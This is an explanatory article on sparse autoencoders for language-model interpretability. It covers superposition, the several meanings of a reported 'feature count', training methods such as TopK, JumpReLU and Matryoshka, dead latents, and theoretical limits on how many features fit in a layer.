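# Sparse autoencoder features in language models and the difficulty of counting them

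## What features are and what is being counted

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers then look at which texts activate each direction, hoping it stands for something recognisable, such as Korean text or academic citations. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

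Papers often report how many "features" an autoencoder has found, with figures ranging from thousands to millions. These figures are hard to compare because one paper may report a setting that the researchers chose before training, another a count that depends on the cut-off used, and another an estimate of something that nobody has yet measured in a language model.

### Activations, neurons and directions

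A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for every token at many places in the network. Interpretability researchers mostly think of an activation with *d* numbers as an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers for each token separately. The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for one layer as

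new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, a token's activation in the residual stream is its starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers hope this sum can also be split into meaningful parts.

The obvious parts to try are neurons, the units inside an MLP. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Since the function acts on each neuron separately, a single neuron could plausibly have a meaning of its own. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single coordinate of the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a model that behaves identically with different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,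 2022) makes essentially this argument about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual words inside a model.

A direction in the space can still carry meaning where a coordinate does not. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" lands near the vector for "queen", as if one direction tracked gender and another royalty. In the general form that Elhage and colleagues use, each feature *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ, and an activation in which several features are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on is the sum

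*h* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …

Projecting *h* onto a feature's direction gives an estimate of how strongly the feature is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in this way. Barez and colleagues separate a weak version, in which some concepts have such directions, from a strong version, in which all of them do. Simple linear classifiers and experiments that add a direction to the activations both support the weak version, but there are counterexamples to the strong version.

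*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on one of these counterexamples, in which the days of the week lie on a circle inside a two-dimensional plane and editing that plane changes the model's answers to questions about days. Some researchers think such circles arise from several correlated one-dimensional features instead. Until someone settles the matter, a tally could reasonably count the days of the week as one feature, two or seven.

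### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Counting features would be close to counting neurons if every neuron responded to one coherent thing. Some do, and researchers call them monosemantic, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons make a network very hard to follow. Olah and colleagues observe that when one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are 25 connections to consider and no way to consider them individually.

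The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues introduced the term to describe how InceptionV1 represents cars. One layer contains a clean car detector, built from detectors for wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish them, and the network needs one fewer neuron. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar arrangement in the early layers of language models, where a combination of neurons marks the phrase "social security" although each neuron also activates for many unrelated phrases.

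In a small example from Shi and colleagues, three features share a two-dimensional space. At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so the three directions are spaced 120 degrees apart around a circle. Each direction has length 1, and its projection onto either of the others is −½. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a feature that is present also shifts the readings for features that are absent. A ReLU can remove some of the interference by setting negative readings to zero.

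| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Features 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, it is recovered perfectly. With two, the readings identify the right pair but at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and the activation is identical to the one for an empty input, so no method could recover them. The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, that is, rarely present. If each of the three occurs independently on one token in a hundred, only about one in a hundred of the tokens with any feature has more than one, so errors are rare.

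Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. Networks without the final ReLU never did this, however sparse the features were. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles.

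### How secure the hypothesis is

The toy networks establish that superposition happens in at least some neural networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes autoencoders trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, claims only this much for them. Researchers now dispute whether superposition also explains what they see in large language models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

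Rotation is the simplest way for one neuron to come to respond to several features. Suppose a network stores two features at right angles, one per neuron, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Shi and colleagues point out that each neuron now responds to both features, even though the directions are still at right angles and the network has no more features than dimensions.

Bricken and colleagues give a less obvious cause, the way language models learn. Suppose a neuron can only be on or off, and there are four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training thus favours a neuron with two unrelated meanings even though nothing is in superposition.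 Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, also challenge the superposition explanation. They trace part of the overlap that researchers credit to superposition back to words with more than one sense.

Defenders of the hypothesis cite results from sparse autoencoders. *Representational Capacity* (2026) treats these results as direct evidence, arguing that the features must share dimensions because researchers extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, which has far fewer dimensions than that. This inference holds only if the millions of directions are the model's own. Researchers choose how many directions an autoencoder has, and any list longer than the number of dimensions must contain overlapping directions, whatever the model is doing. Shi and colleagues point out that the extra width supplies candidates but does not establish that they are the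 trained model's features. The candidates' interpretability is some evidence that they track real structure, but it can't by itself establish how many features the model has.

### Features, latents and motifs

The word "feature" has no agreed definition, which causes much of the confusion. Gurnee and colleagues use it to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise. Barez and colleagues mean a structure in the model's activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a mathematical treatment, defines features by the text alone, so they can exist without any model. These definitions would give different totals for the same network, because a model may fail to represent a property that any reader would notice, or rely on one that people have no name for.

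It helps to keep "feature" for a property of the input that the model itself represents, and to call one unit of a trained sparse autoencoder a "latent". Each latent has a decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. A latent is a candidate for a feature. Many papers, including one by Bricken and colleagues, call latents "features" from the start, which makes it easy to miss that the match between a latent and a feature still has to be shown.

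Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The claim that some method can read a property from the activations ranks near the bottom. The claim that a method has identified the direction the model actually uses ranks higher, and the claim that changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected route ranks higher still. A latent that activates reliably on French text meets the lowest of these three standards and may fail the others.

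"Motif" has an older and a newer use. Olah and colleagues borrowed the word from systems biology for their work on circuits, which are sets of features together with the weights that connect them. A circuit motif is an abstract pattern of connections that recurs across circuits. In the motif they call "unioning over cases", for example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways, then merges them into a unit that responds to both. A motif like this involves many features, and the same motif can appear with quite different features, so a count of motifs is a poor guide to the number of features.

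The word "motif", when applied to activations instead of connections, means a recurring pattern that a person can describe. In practice, a motif is a latent or a neuron that has passed some stated test of interpretability. The term does not imply that the model uses the pattern.

### Five different numbers

With these distinctions in hand, "the number of features" comes apart into at least five quantities.

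| Quantity | How to obtain it | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size: all the latents in the autoencoder | Read it from the settings | The researchers' choice before training |
| Latents that ever activate | Run text through the model and count | The amount and type of text |
| Latents judged interpretable | Apply a test to each latent, or to a sample | The test and its pass mark |
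| Distinct directions | Merge latents with nearly identical decoder directions | The similarity cut-off and the rule for merging |
| Features the model itself uses | No established method | Unknown |

Dictionary size is the only one of the five that can be determined without further decisions, and it is the least informative. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, all on the same layer of 512 neurons.

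The number of latents that ever activate can be measured directly for a fixed sample of text, but it depends on the sample's size because some latents activate rarely. A latent that activates on average once in ten million tokens has roughly a one-in-ten chance of activating in a sample of a million, so it will usually count as dead in a short test and alive in a long one. The number also depends on the training method. Bricken and colleagues noticed that some units stopped activating as training went on, and periodically reset them to keep more of the dictionary in use.

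Counting interpretable latents also requires a judgement about meaning. A person or program must decide whether a description fits well enough, and how narrow a latent can be before it counts as a fragment. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult even for single neurons, because whether a neuron responds to one thing depends on whether one treats that thing as a single feature or a combination of related ones.

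The number of features left after removing near-duplicates depends on the similarity threshold and on the rule for grouping similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if three decoder directions lie in a plane at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, and any pair with a cosine above 0.9 counts as duplicates, then the first and second are duplicates (0.94), as are the second and third, but the first and third are not (0.77). A rule that merges chains of neighbours leaves one direction, while a rule that requires every member of a group to resemble every other leaves two.

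Most readers probably take a feature count to mean the number of features the model itself uses. None of the other four numbers gives a lower or upper bound on it, because an autoencoder may split one feature among several latents and miss other features altogether. Finding a direction that controls a behaviour may not settle the count either. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less likely to decline a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways. Elhage and colleagues could determine the true number in their toy networks because they had made the features themselves and could check in the weights which ones the network had stored. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model.

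## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers train sparse autoencoders on the model's activations alone, with no labels for what any latent should mean. Training pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation accurately from only a few latents. Researchers hope that the directions that do this best are the ones the language model uses.

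### Collecting the activations

A researcher first picks a model and a site within it. Bricken and colleagues chose the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used the residual stream three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They wanted a layer that would contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

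Other projects cover a whole model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models. Each autoencoder covers one site, and every layer has three sites: the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream after the MLP. Because the residual stream carries information forward, dictionaries at several layers can each learn the same feature, and adding up their latents would count it several times. When McDougall and colleagues joined dictionaries from different layers, they found latents that represented more or less the same concept.

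Researchers next run text through the model and store the activations. Bricken and colleagues used 40 million passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, and kept the activations for 250 tokens from each, or 10 billion in all. They shuffled the activations so that each training batch mixed activations from many passages, and they never used the same one twice because repetition gave worse results.

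A latent can't come to represent something that never appears in the training text. For the versions of Gemma 3 tuned for conversation, McDougall and colleagues took autoencoders trained on ordinary text and trained them further on chats, using prompts from public datasets and the models' own replies. Passage length may matter too. Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledge may be too short to show a model's most interesting behaviour.

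### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The researcher then sets the dictionary size, often as a multiple of the number of dimensions in the activation. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), for example, uses a multiple of 32 on a residual stream with 512 dimensions, which gives 16,384 latents.

The original design, from Bricken and colleagues, has an encoder that turns an activation into latent strengths and a decoder that turns the strengths back into an activation. In a notation that continues the one used above for features, the steps are

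*p* = *E*(*h* − *c*) + *b*

*z* = ReLU(*p*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *h* | The model's activation for one token, a list of *d* numbers |
| *c* | A learned offset of *d* numbers, roughly the centre of the activations |
| *E* | The encoder matrix, with one row of *d* weights for each of the *m* latents |
| *b* | The encoder bias, one number per latent, which makes the latent easier or harder to activate |
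| *p* | The pre-activations, one number per latent |
| *z* | The latent strengths after ReLU has set negative pre-activations to zero |
| *D* | The decoder matrix, whose *m* columns are the decoder directions |
| *ĥ* | The reconstruction of *h* |
| ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² | The squared error: the squared differences between *h* and *ĥ*, added up |
| ‖*z*‖₁ | The L1 penalty: the latent strengths added up |
| λ | A number, chosen by the researcher, that sets the weight of the penalty |

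If *v*ᵢ is the decoder direction of latent *i*, the third line is the same as

*ĥ* = *c* + *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*v*ₘ

Apart from the offset, the autoencoder's reconstruction has the same form as the sum of features in the linear representation hypothesis. But the autoencoder produces a sum of this form for any activations, so the resemblance is not evidence that its latents are features.

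Training starts from random directions. At each step, the computer takes a batch of activations, computes the average loss and adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* slightly to reduce it. Bricken and colleagues took a million steps with 8,192 activations in each. After every step, they rescaled the decoder directions to length 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

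The encoder and decoder have separate weights because an encoder row, unlike a decoder direction, determines when the latent activates. Bricken and colleagues found three latents with similar decoder directions for different kinds of base64 text (data written out as letters and digits). The latents' encoder rows pointed further apart, which helped to separate the three kinds. If latents with similar decoder directions are merged before counting, these three could be counted as one, even though they activate on different text.

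A single matrix followed by a ReLU is a crude way to find the best combination of latents for an activation. Slower methods that improve the combination over many steps can do better. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model cannot access. Shi and colleagues note that later researchers repeated this argument without testing it.

### One activation, worked through

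Suppose an activation has three numbers, *h* = (1.3, 0.4, 0.15), the offset *c* is zero, the dictionary has four latents, and λ is 0.2. Each latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Projection plus bias | Pre-activation | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.3 − 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.4 − 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.15 − 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
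| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | −0.4 + 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

Three latents are active. The reconstruction is 1.2 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.05 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 0.3, 0.05). Each number is 0.1 too low, so the squared error is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. The strengths add up to 1.55, so the penalty is 0.2 × 1.55 = 0.31, and the loss is 0.34.

Two measures summarise how well an autoencoder does. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, and this token contributes 3 to the average. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

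explained variance = 1 − (total squared error) ÷ (total squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the mean activation is zero, this token's squared distance from the mean is 1.3² + 0.4² + 0.15² = 1.8725, and the reconstruction accounts for 1 − 0.03 ÷ 1.8725, or 98.4 per cent, of it. In practice, researchers sum the squared errors and the squared distances over many tokens before dividing.

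A low L0 and a high explained variance are necessary for a useful dictionary, but they don't show that its latents are features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of a dictionary of unlimited size that has a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, but it would reveal no structure.

Explained variance is also a poor measure of whether the reconstruction preserves the information the model uses. To test this, researchers replace the real activations with reconstructions while the model runs and measure how much worse its predictions become. The result depends heavily on the baseline. Gao and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 with their largest autoencoder. The reconstruction preserved 98.2 per cent of performance compared with setting the residual stream to zero, which ruins the model. But GPT-4's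 predictions with the reconstruction were only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

The reconstruction in the example was too low by 0.1 everywhere, although strengths of 1.3, 0.4 and 0.15 would have reduced the squared error to zero. With those strengths, the penalty would have been 0.2 × 1.85 = 0.37, which is higher than the example's total loss of 0.34. When the latents' directions are at right angles, the loss is lowest when every active strength is too small by λ/2. Researchers call this shrinkage.

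Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, since sparsity means having few of them. But this number changes in jumps, and a small change to a weight usually leaves it the same, so gradient descent can't use it to determine which way to adjust the weight. The L1 penalty changes smoothly and pushes weak latents to zero, but it also penalises strong latents more the more strongly they activate.

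Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They kept the same latents active on each token and recalculated only their strengths to give the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders the strengths rose on average, as expected if the penalty had been lowering them. Correcting the strengths after training only partly fixes the problem, because the penalty can also lead the autoencoder to learn worse directions.

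### Other ways to enforce sparsity

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) addressed shrinkage by splitting the encoder into two paths. One path, the gate, determines whether a latent is active, and the other estimates its strength, whereas a ReLU does both at once. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it does not directly reduce the strengths. The gate is a step from 0 to 1, which again gives gradient descent no signal, so they penalise the positive part of the gate's input. They also train the autoencoder to reconstruct the activation from those same values, so that the gate learns to select useful latents. This extra reconstruction increases the computation per training update by up to 50 per cent.

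Shi and colleagues found in their tests that gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ReLU autoencoders for similar reconstruction quality. They report that most of this gain came from better directions and only a small part from removing shrinkage.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, drops the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest pre-activations for each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on squared error alone. Researchers can choose L0 directly instead of tuning λ to reach it, which makes it easier to compare autoencoders fairly. The drawback is that every token gets exactly *k* latents, whether it is a comma or a technical term.

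BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the *B* × *k* largest pre-activations across a batch of *B* tokens, so *k* is only the average number of latents kept per token (*VFUSE*, 2026). Suppose *k* is 1, and the token from the example shares a batch with one whose pre-activations are all below 0.2. The two largest values in the batch are 1.2 and 0.3, both from the first token, so the second token gets no latents. Whether a latent is active therefore depends partly on the other tokens in the batch.

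JumpReLU removes that dependence by giving each latent a threshold of its own. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train such autoencoders to reduce the number of active latents itself:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀

Here ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of latents with a strength above zero. An active latent adds the same penalty at a strength of 0.2 as at 20, so the penalty no longer causes shrinkage. Because this number changes in jumps, training uses straight-through estimators, which supply an approximate gradient where the true one is zero. The gated design is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder if its two paths share their weights up to scale.

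The choice of rule changes how many latents are active even when the pre-activations stay the same, as the earlier example shows:

| Rule | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3 | (1.2, 0.3, 0.05) | 0.03 | 98.4% |
| Threshold of 0.1 | 2 | (1.2, 0.3, 0) | 0.0425 | 97.7% |
| TopK with *k* = 1 | 1 | (1.2, 0, 0) | 0.1925 | 89.7% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the last two rules, because the encoder in the example has learned to give readings that are 0.1 too low. Training with TopK or JumpReLU would not cause this underestimate.

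Researchers can also shape the dictionary with additional penalties. McDougall and colleagues used one penalty that grows as the number of active latents moves away from a target, and another that discourages latents from activating very often. A strong version of the second penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Such a dictionary lacks very common latents because of the penalty, so their absence is not evidence about Gemma 3 itself.

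### Matryoshka training and the choice of target

Sparsity creates a problem when one concept includes another. Suppose one latent represents animals and another represents dogs. Both should be active on the word "dog", but the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by building the animal direction into the dog latent. The animal latent then activates on every animal except dogs. This is called feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one also represents the general concept.

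Matryoshka training, named after nested Russian dolls, is meant to prevent this. The researcher picks a series of sizes, such as the first 4,096 latents, the first 16,384 and the full dictionary, and requires each group to rebuild the activation without help from the latents that come after it:

loss = *w*₁‖*h* − *ĥ*⁽¹⁾‖² + *w*₂‖*h* − *ĥ*⁽²⁾‖² + …

Here *ĥ*⁽¹⁾ is the reconstruction from the first group, *ĥ*⁽²⁾ is the reconstruction from the second, and the *w*s are weights. If the dog latent is outside the first group, that group still has to reconstruct dog inputs without it, so training encourages the animal latent to stay active on them. The method can be combined with any of the activation rules above. Shi and colleagues caution that researchers impose the nested order. If early latents turn out to be general and later ones specific, the training method is at least partly responsible.

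All these designs are still trained mainly to minimize squared error, which gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, though the model may make little use of some of that variation. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the values along that direction with those from other inputs, on every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. A second autoencoder, which the experimenters trained to preserve the model's predictions and later activations, used two latents for the cluster. Changing only the training target can therefore change the number of latents for the same structure by a factor of about 300.

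### Dead latents

Latents that stop activating during training tend to stay dead. If a latent's pre-activation is below zero on every input, its strength under ReLU is always zero. Small changes to its weights make no difference to the loss, so gradient descent doesn't update the weights. The same thing happens under TopK to a latent that never ranks among the *k* largest. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents rises when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) is too high, the batches are too small, the data is repetitive or training runs for too many steps.

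Projects also differ in how long a latent must be silent before it counts as dead. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations, while Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. Their counts of dead latents are therefore not directly comparable.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them at four points during training. The procedure runs as follows:

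1. Find the latents that have been silent for the past 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activations.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these activations at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss. An activation with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to come up.
4. Point the latent's decoder direction at the chosen activation.
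5. Point its encoder row the same way, but make the row only a fifth as long as the average for living latents, and set the bias to zero.
6. Clear the optimiser's record of past adjustments to those weights.

Resampling reinitializes the latent to represent an input that the dictionary reconstructs poorly. The new encoder row is short, so the latent activates weakly at first and disrupts the other latents less. Even so, the loss jumped at each resampling, and resampling too often made training fail.

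Gao and colleagues use a gentler method, an auxiliary loss that applies throughout training. After the normal reconstruction, there is an error left over, *e* = *h* − *ĥ*. The method selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses them alone to produce an estimate *ê* of that error. The total loss becomes

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α‖*e* − *ê*‖²

with α typically 1/32. Dead latents now receive a gradient that draws them towards whatever the living ones have missed, at a cost of about 10 per cent more computation. Gao and colleagues also start each encoder row pointing in the same direction as its decoder direction. With both measures, all but a small share of latents stayed alive in their largest dictionary.

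A latent that activates may still not represent anything. Bricken and colleagues found many latents that activated on only about one token in ten million and were almost never interpretable. They concluded that these latents were probably a by-product of training the autoencoder, not a property of the transformer. Gao and colleagues saw no separate group of such latents in their dictionaries, so its presence may depend on the training recipe. Either way, reducing the number of dead latents brings the number that ever activate closer to the dictionary size.

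### Inspecting the latents

After training, researchers run text through the model again and record where each latent activates. Bricken and colleagues did this with 100 million tokens and displayed each example with four tokens of context on either side. They sampled weak activations as well as strong ones, because a latent can look coherent when it activates strongly but respond to unrelated things when it activates weakly. They also listed the next tokens that each latent makes more likely, which gives separate evidence of its meaning. A person or a language model then writes a description, which is the first step where anyone considers what the latent means.

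### Designs and training lengths in 2026

Researchers have not settled on one design for sparse autoencoders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, and Matryoshka combined with BatchTopK). *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses the same four and TopK on a layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* uses TopK for the autoencoders it trains. *Mind the Tail* (2026), which studies an image model, combines Matryoshka training with each of ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK.

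Many researchers download a public collection of autoencoders instead of training their own, which makes the choices of the collection's designers especially influential. Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, December 2025) combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses that collection for its main results.

Sparse autoencoders differ more in training length than in design. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an autoencoder needs before it stops improving grows roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. Doubling the dictionary requires about one and a half times as much data. They lacked the resources to train their largest autoencoder that long. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the first Gemma Scope collection used 4 billion tokens for its dictionaries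 of about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those of about a million. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders trained for that paper used 50 million tokens.

Short training affects rare features most. A feature present on one token in ten million would appear about five times in 50 million tokens and 1,600 times in 16 billion. The autoencoder is unlikely to learn it from five examples, so the feature's absence from a briefly trained dictionary is almost no evidence that the model lacks it.

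The table lists each of these choices with the counts it can change. None of the choices changes the model's own features, but the choice of site determines which features an autoencoder could find.

| Choice | Common options | Counts it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Residual stream, MLP or attention output, in one layer or all | Latents that ever activate, interpretable latents and distinct directions; totals across layers can include the same feature repeatedly |
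| Text | General text or chats | Latents that ever activate and interpretable latents, especially for specialised subjects |
| Dictionary size | About 16,000 to 1 million latents, sometimes more | Sets the total number of latents and so the maximum for the other three counts |
| Sparsity | An average of about 10 to 160 active latents per token | Latents active on one token, directly; dead and interpretable latents, indirectly |
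| Activation rule | ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU, with or without Matryoshka training | Latents active on one token, dead latents, and how many latents share one concept |
| Training length | 50 million to 16 billion tokens | Latents for rare features, and how many latents have died |

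## Whether theory predicts a fixed number of features

Mathematics limits how many features a layer could hold, but this limit doesn't give the actual number, because a layer need not be full. If theory gave that number in advance, researchers could match the dictionary size to it, and the other training choices would matter less.

### How many directions fit

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* uses random directions to prove how many nearly orthogonal ones fit in *d* dimensions. Toss a coin for each of a direction's *d* coordinates and set it to +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*. Two such directions agree on about half their coordinates and disagree on the rest, so the cosine between them is usually close to zero. The chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2exp(−*d*μ²/2). Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that a set of *N* directions with no overlap above μ must exist whenever

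*N* < exp(*d*μ²/4)

At least about 28,000 directions fit in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, if the overlap between any two may reach 0.1. If the overlap may reach 0.2, at least about 6 × 10¹⁷ fit. The maximum may be higher in both cases.

However, the overlap can't shrink to zero when the number of directions *N* exceeds the number of dimensions *d*. By the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, at least one pair must have a cosine of at least √((*N* − *d*)/(*d*(*N* − 1))) in absolute value. For three directions in a plane, this is ½, the overlap of the 120-degree arrangement. For 4,096 dimensions, the bound stays below 1/64 however large *N* becomes, so it doesn't cap the number of features.

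### Why reading features out costs more

Later layers must also be able to read the features. The simplest reader projects the activation onto one direction per feature. If *k* features are present with strengths of at most 1, and no two directions overlap by more than μ, interference can shift a reading by up to *k*μ. Keeping every error below ε therefore requires an overlap of at most ε/*k*. For 4,096 dimensions and an error of at most 0.5, the random construction gives:

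| Features present at once | Largest overlap allowed | Directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | About 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 0.1 | About 28,000 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 4,096, all at right angles (the formula gives only 13) |

In this construction, the width needed grows with *k*² log *N*. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* also shows that no linear reader can do much better, since all of them need a width of at least order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*N*/*k*). A method that searches for the sparsest combination of features can work with a width of order *k* log(*N*/*k*), but a transformer layer has no obvious way to run such a search. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear reader doesn't reduce the required width much.

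These results require the reader to succeed on every possible combination of *k* features. Average accuracy is much easier to achieve. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features that share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down, each present independently with probability *p*. Two ReLU readers, one for each sign, fail only when both features are present. The share of each feature's variance that they recover is

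*R*² = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

or about 99 per cent when *p* is 0.01. The best linear reader recovers 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

A network needs more width to compute new features than to store them. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for networks of fixed depth that must be able to compute any set of yes-or-no functions from a certain family. The number of functions can grow no faster than roughly the square of the width, whereas the number of yes-or-no features a layer can store grows exponentially with the width. So a layer's capacity depends on how the rest of the network must use the features.

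### When only one dictionary fits

Even if capacity leaves the number open, the activations themselves might determine it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which they would. They suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* directions from a list of *M*, and they call the listed features atoms. They then require the following:

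- **Sparsity and distinct directions.** Any combination of up to 2*K* directions must keep at least a fixed fraction of the length it would have if they were all at right angles. Two different sums of *K* atoms then can't give the same activation.
- **Varied data.** Every set of *K* atoms must occur together, with strengths varied enough that the activations don't all fall on a few lower-dimensional slices.

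Under these conditions, no other dictionary with equally distinct directions can describe all the activations with fewer than *K* latents per input. The number *M* has a definite meaning because it is the size of the smallest dictionary that describes every activation exactly with fewer than 2*K* active latents. The distinctness condition also rules out Gao and colleagues' extreme case of one latent per activation, because many of the directions would be nearly identical.

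The theorem assumes that atoms exist, so it can't show that a language model has any. It also fails when two features always occur together. Suppose their true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If their strengths are always equal, every activation is a multiple of (1, 1), and one latent in that direction reconstructs it perfectly. A sparsity penalty then favours one latent over two, and the activations contain no evidence that there were two features.

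Letting the strengths vary between 1 and 2 restores the count but not the directions. Take the activation (1.5, 1.2):

| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Latent strengths | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.5 and 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Rival | (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5 | 1.34 and 0.67 | 2.01 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation in the range with no more than two latents. Training with an L1 penalty would favor the wrong one, because its latents' strengths add up to less. Only inputs with one feature and not the other can rule it out, because it would need a negative strength to produce (1, 0), which a ReLU doesn't allow. Two features of the same model could therefore be inseparable in one collection of text and easy to separate in another.

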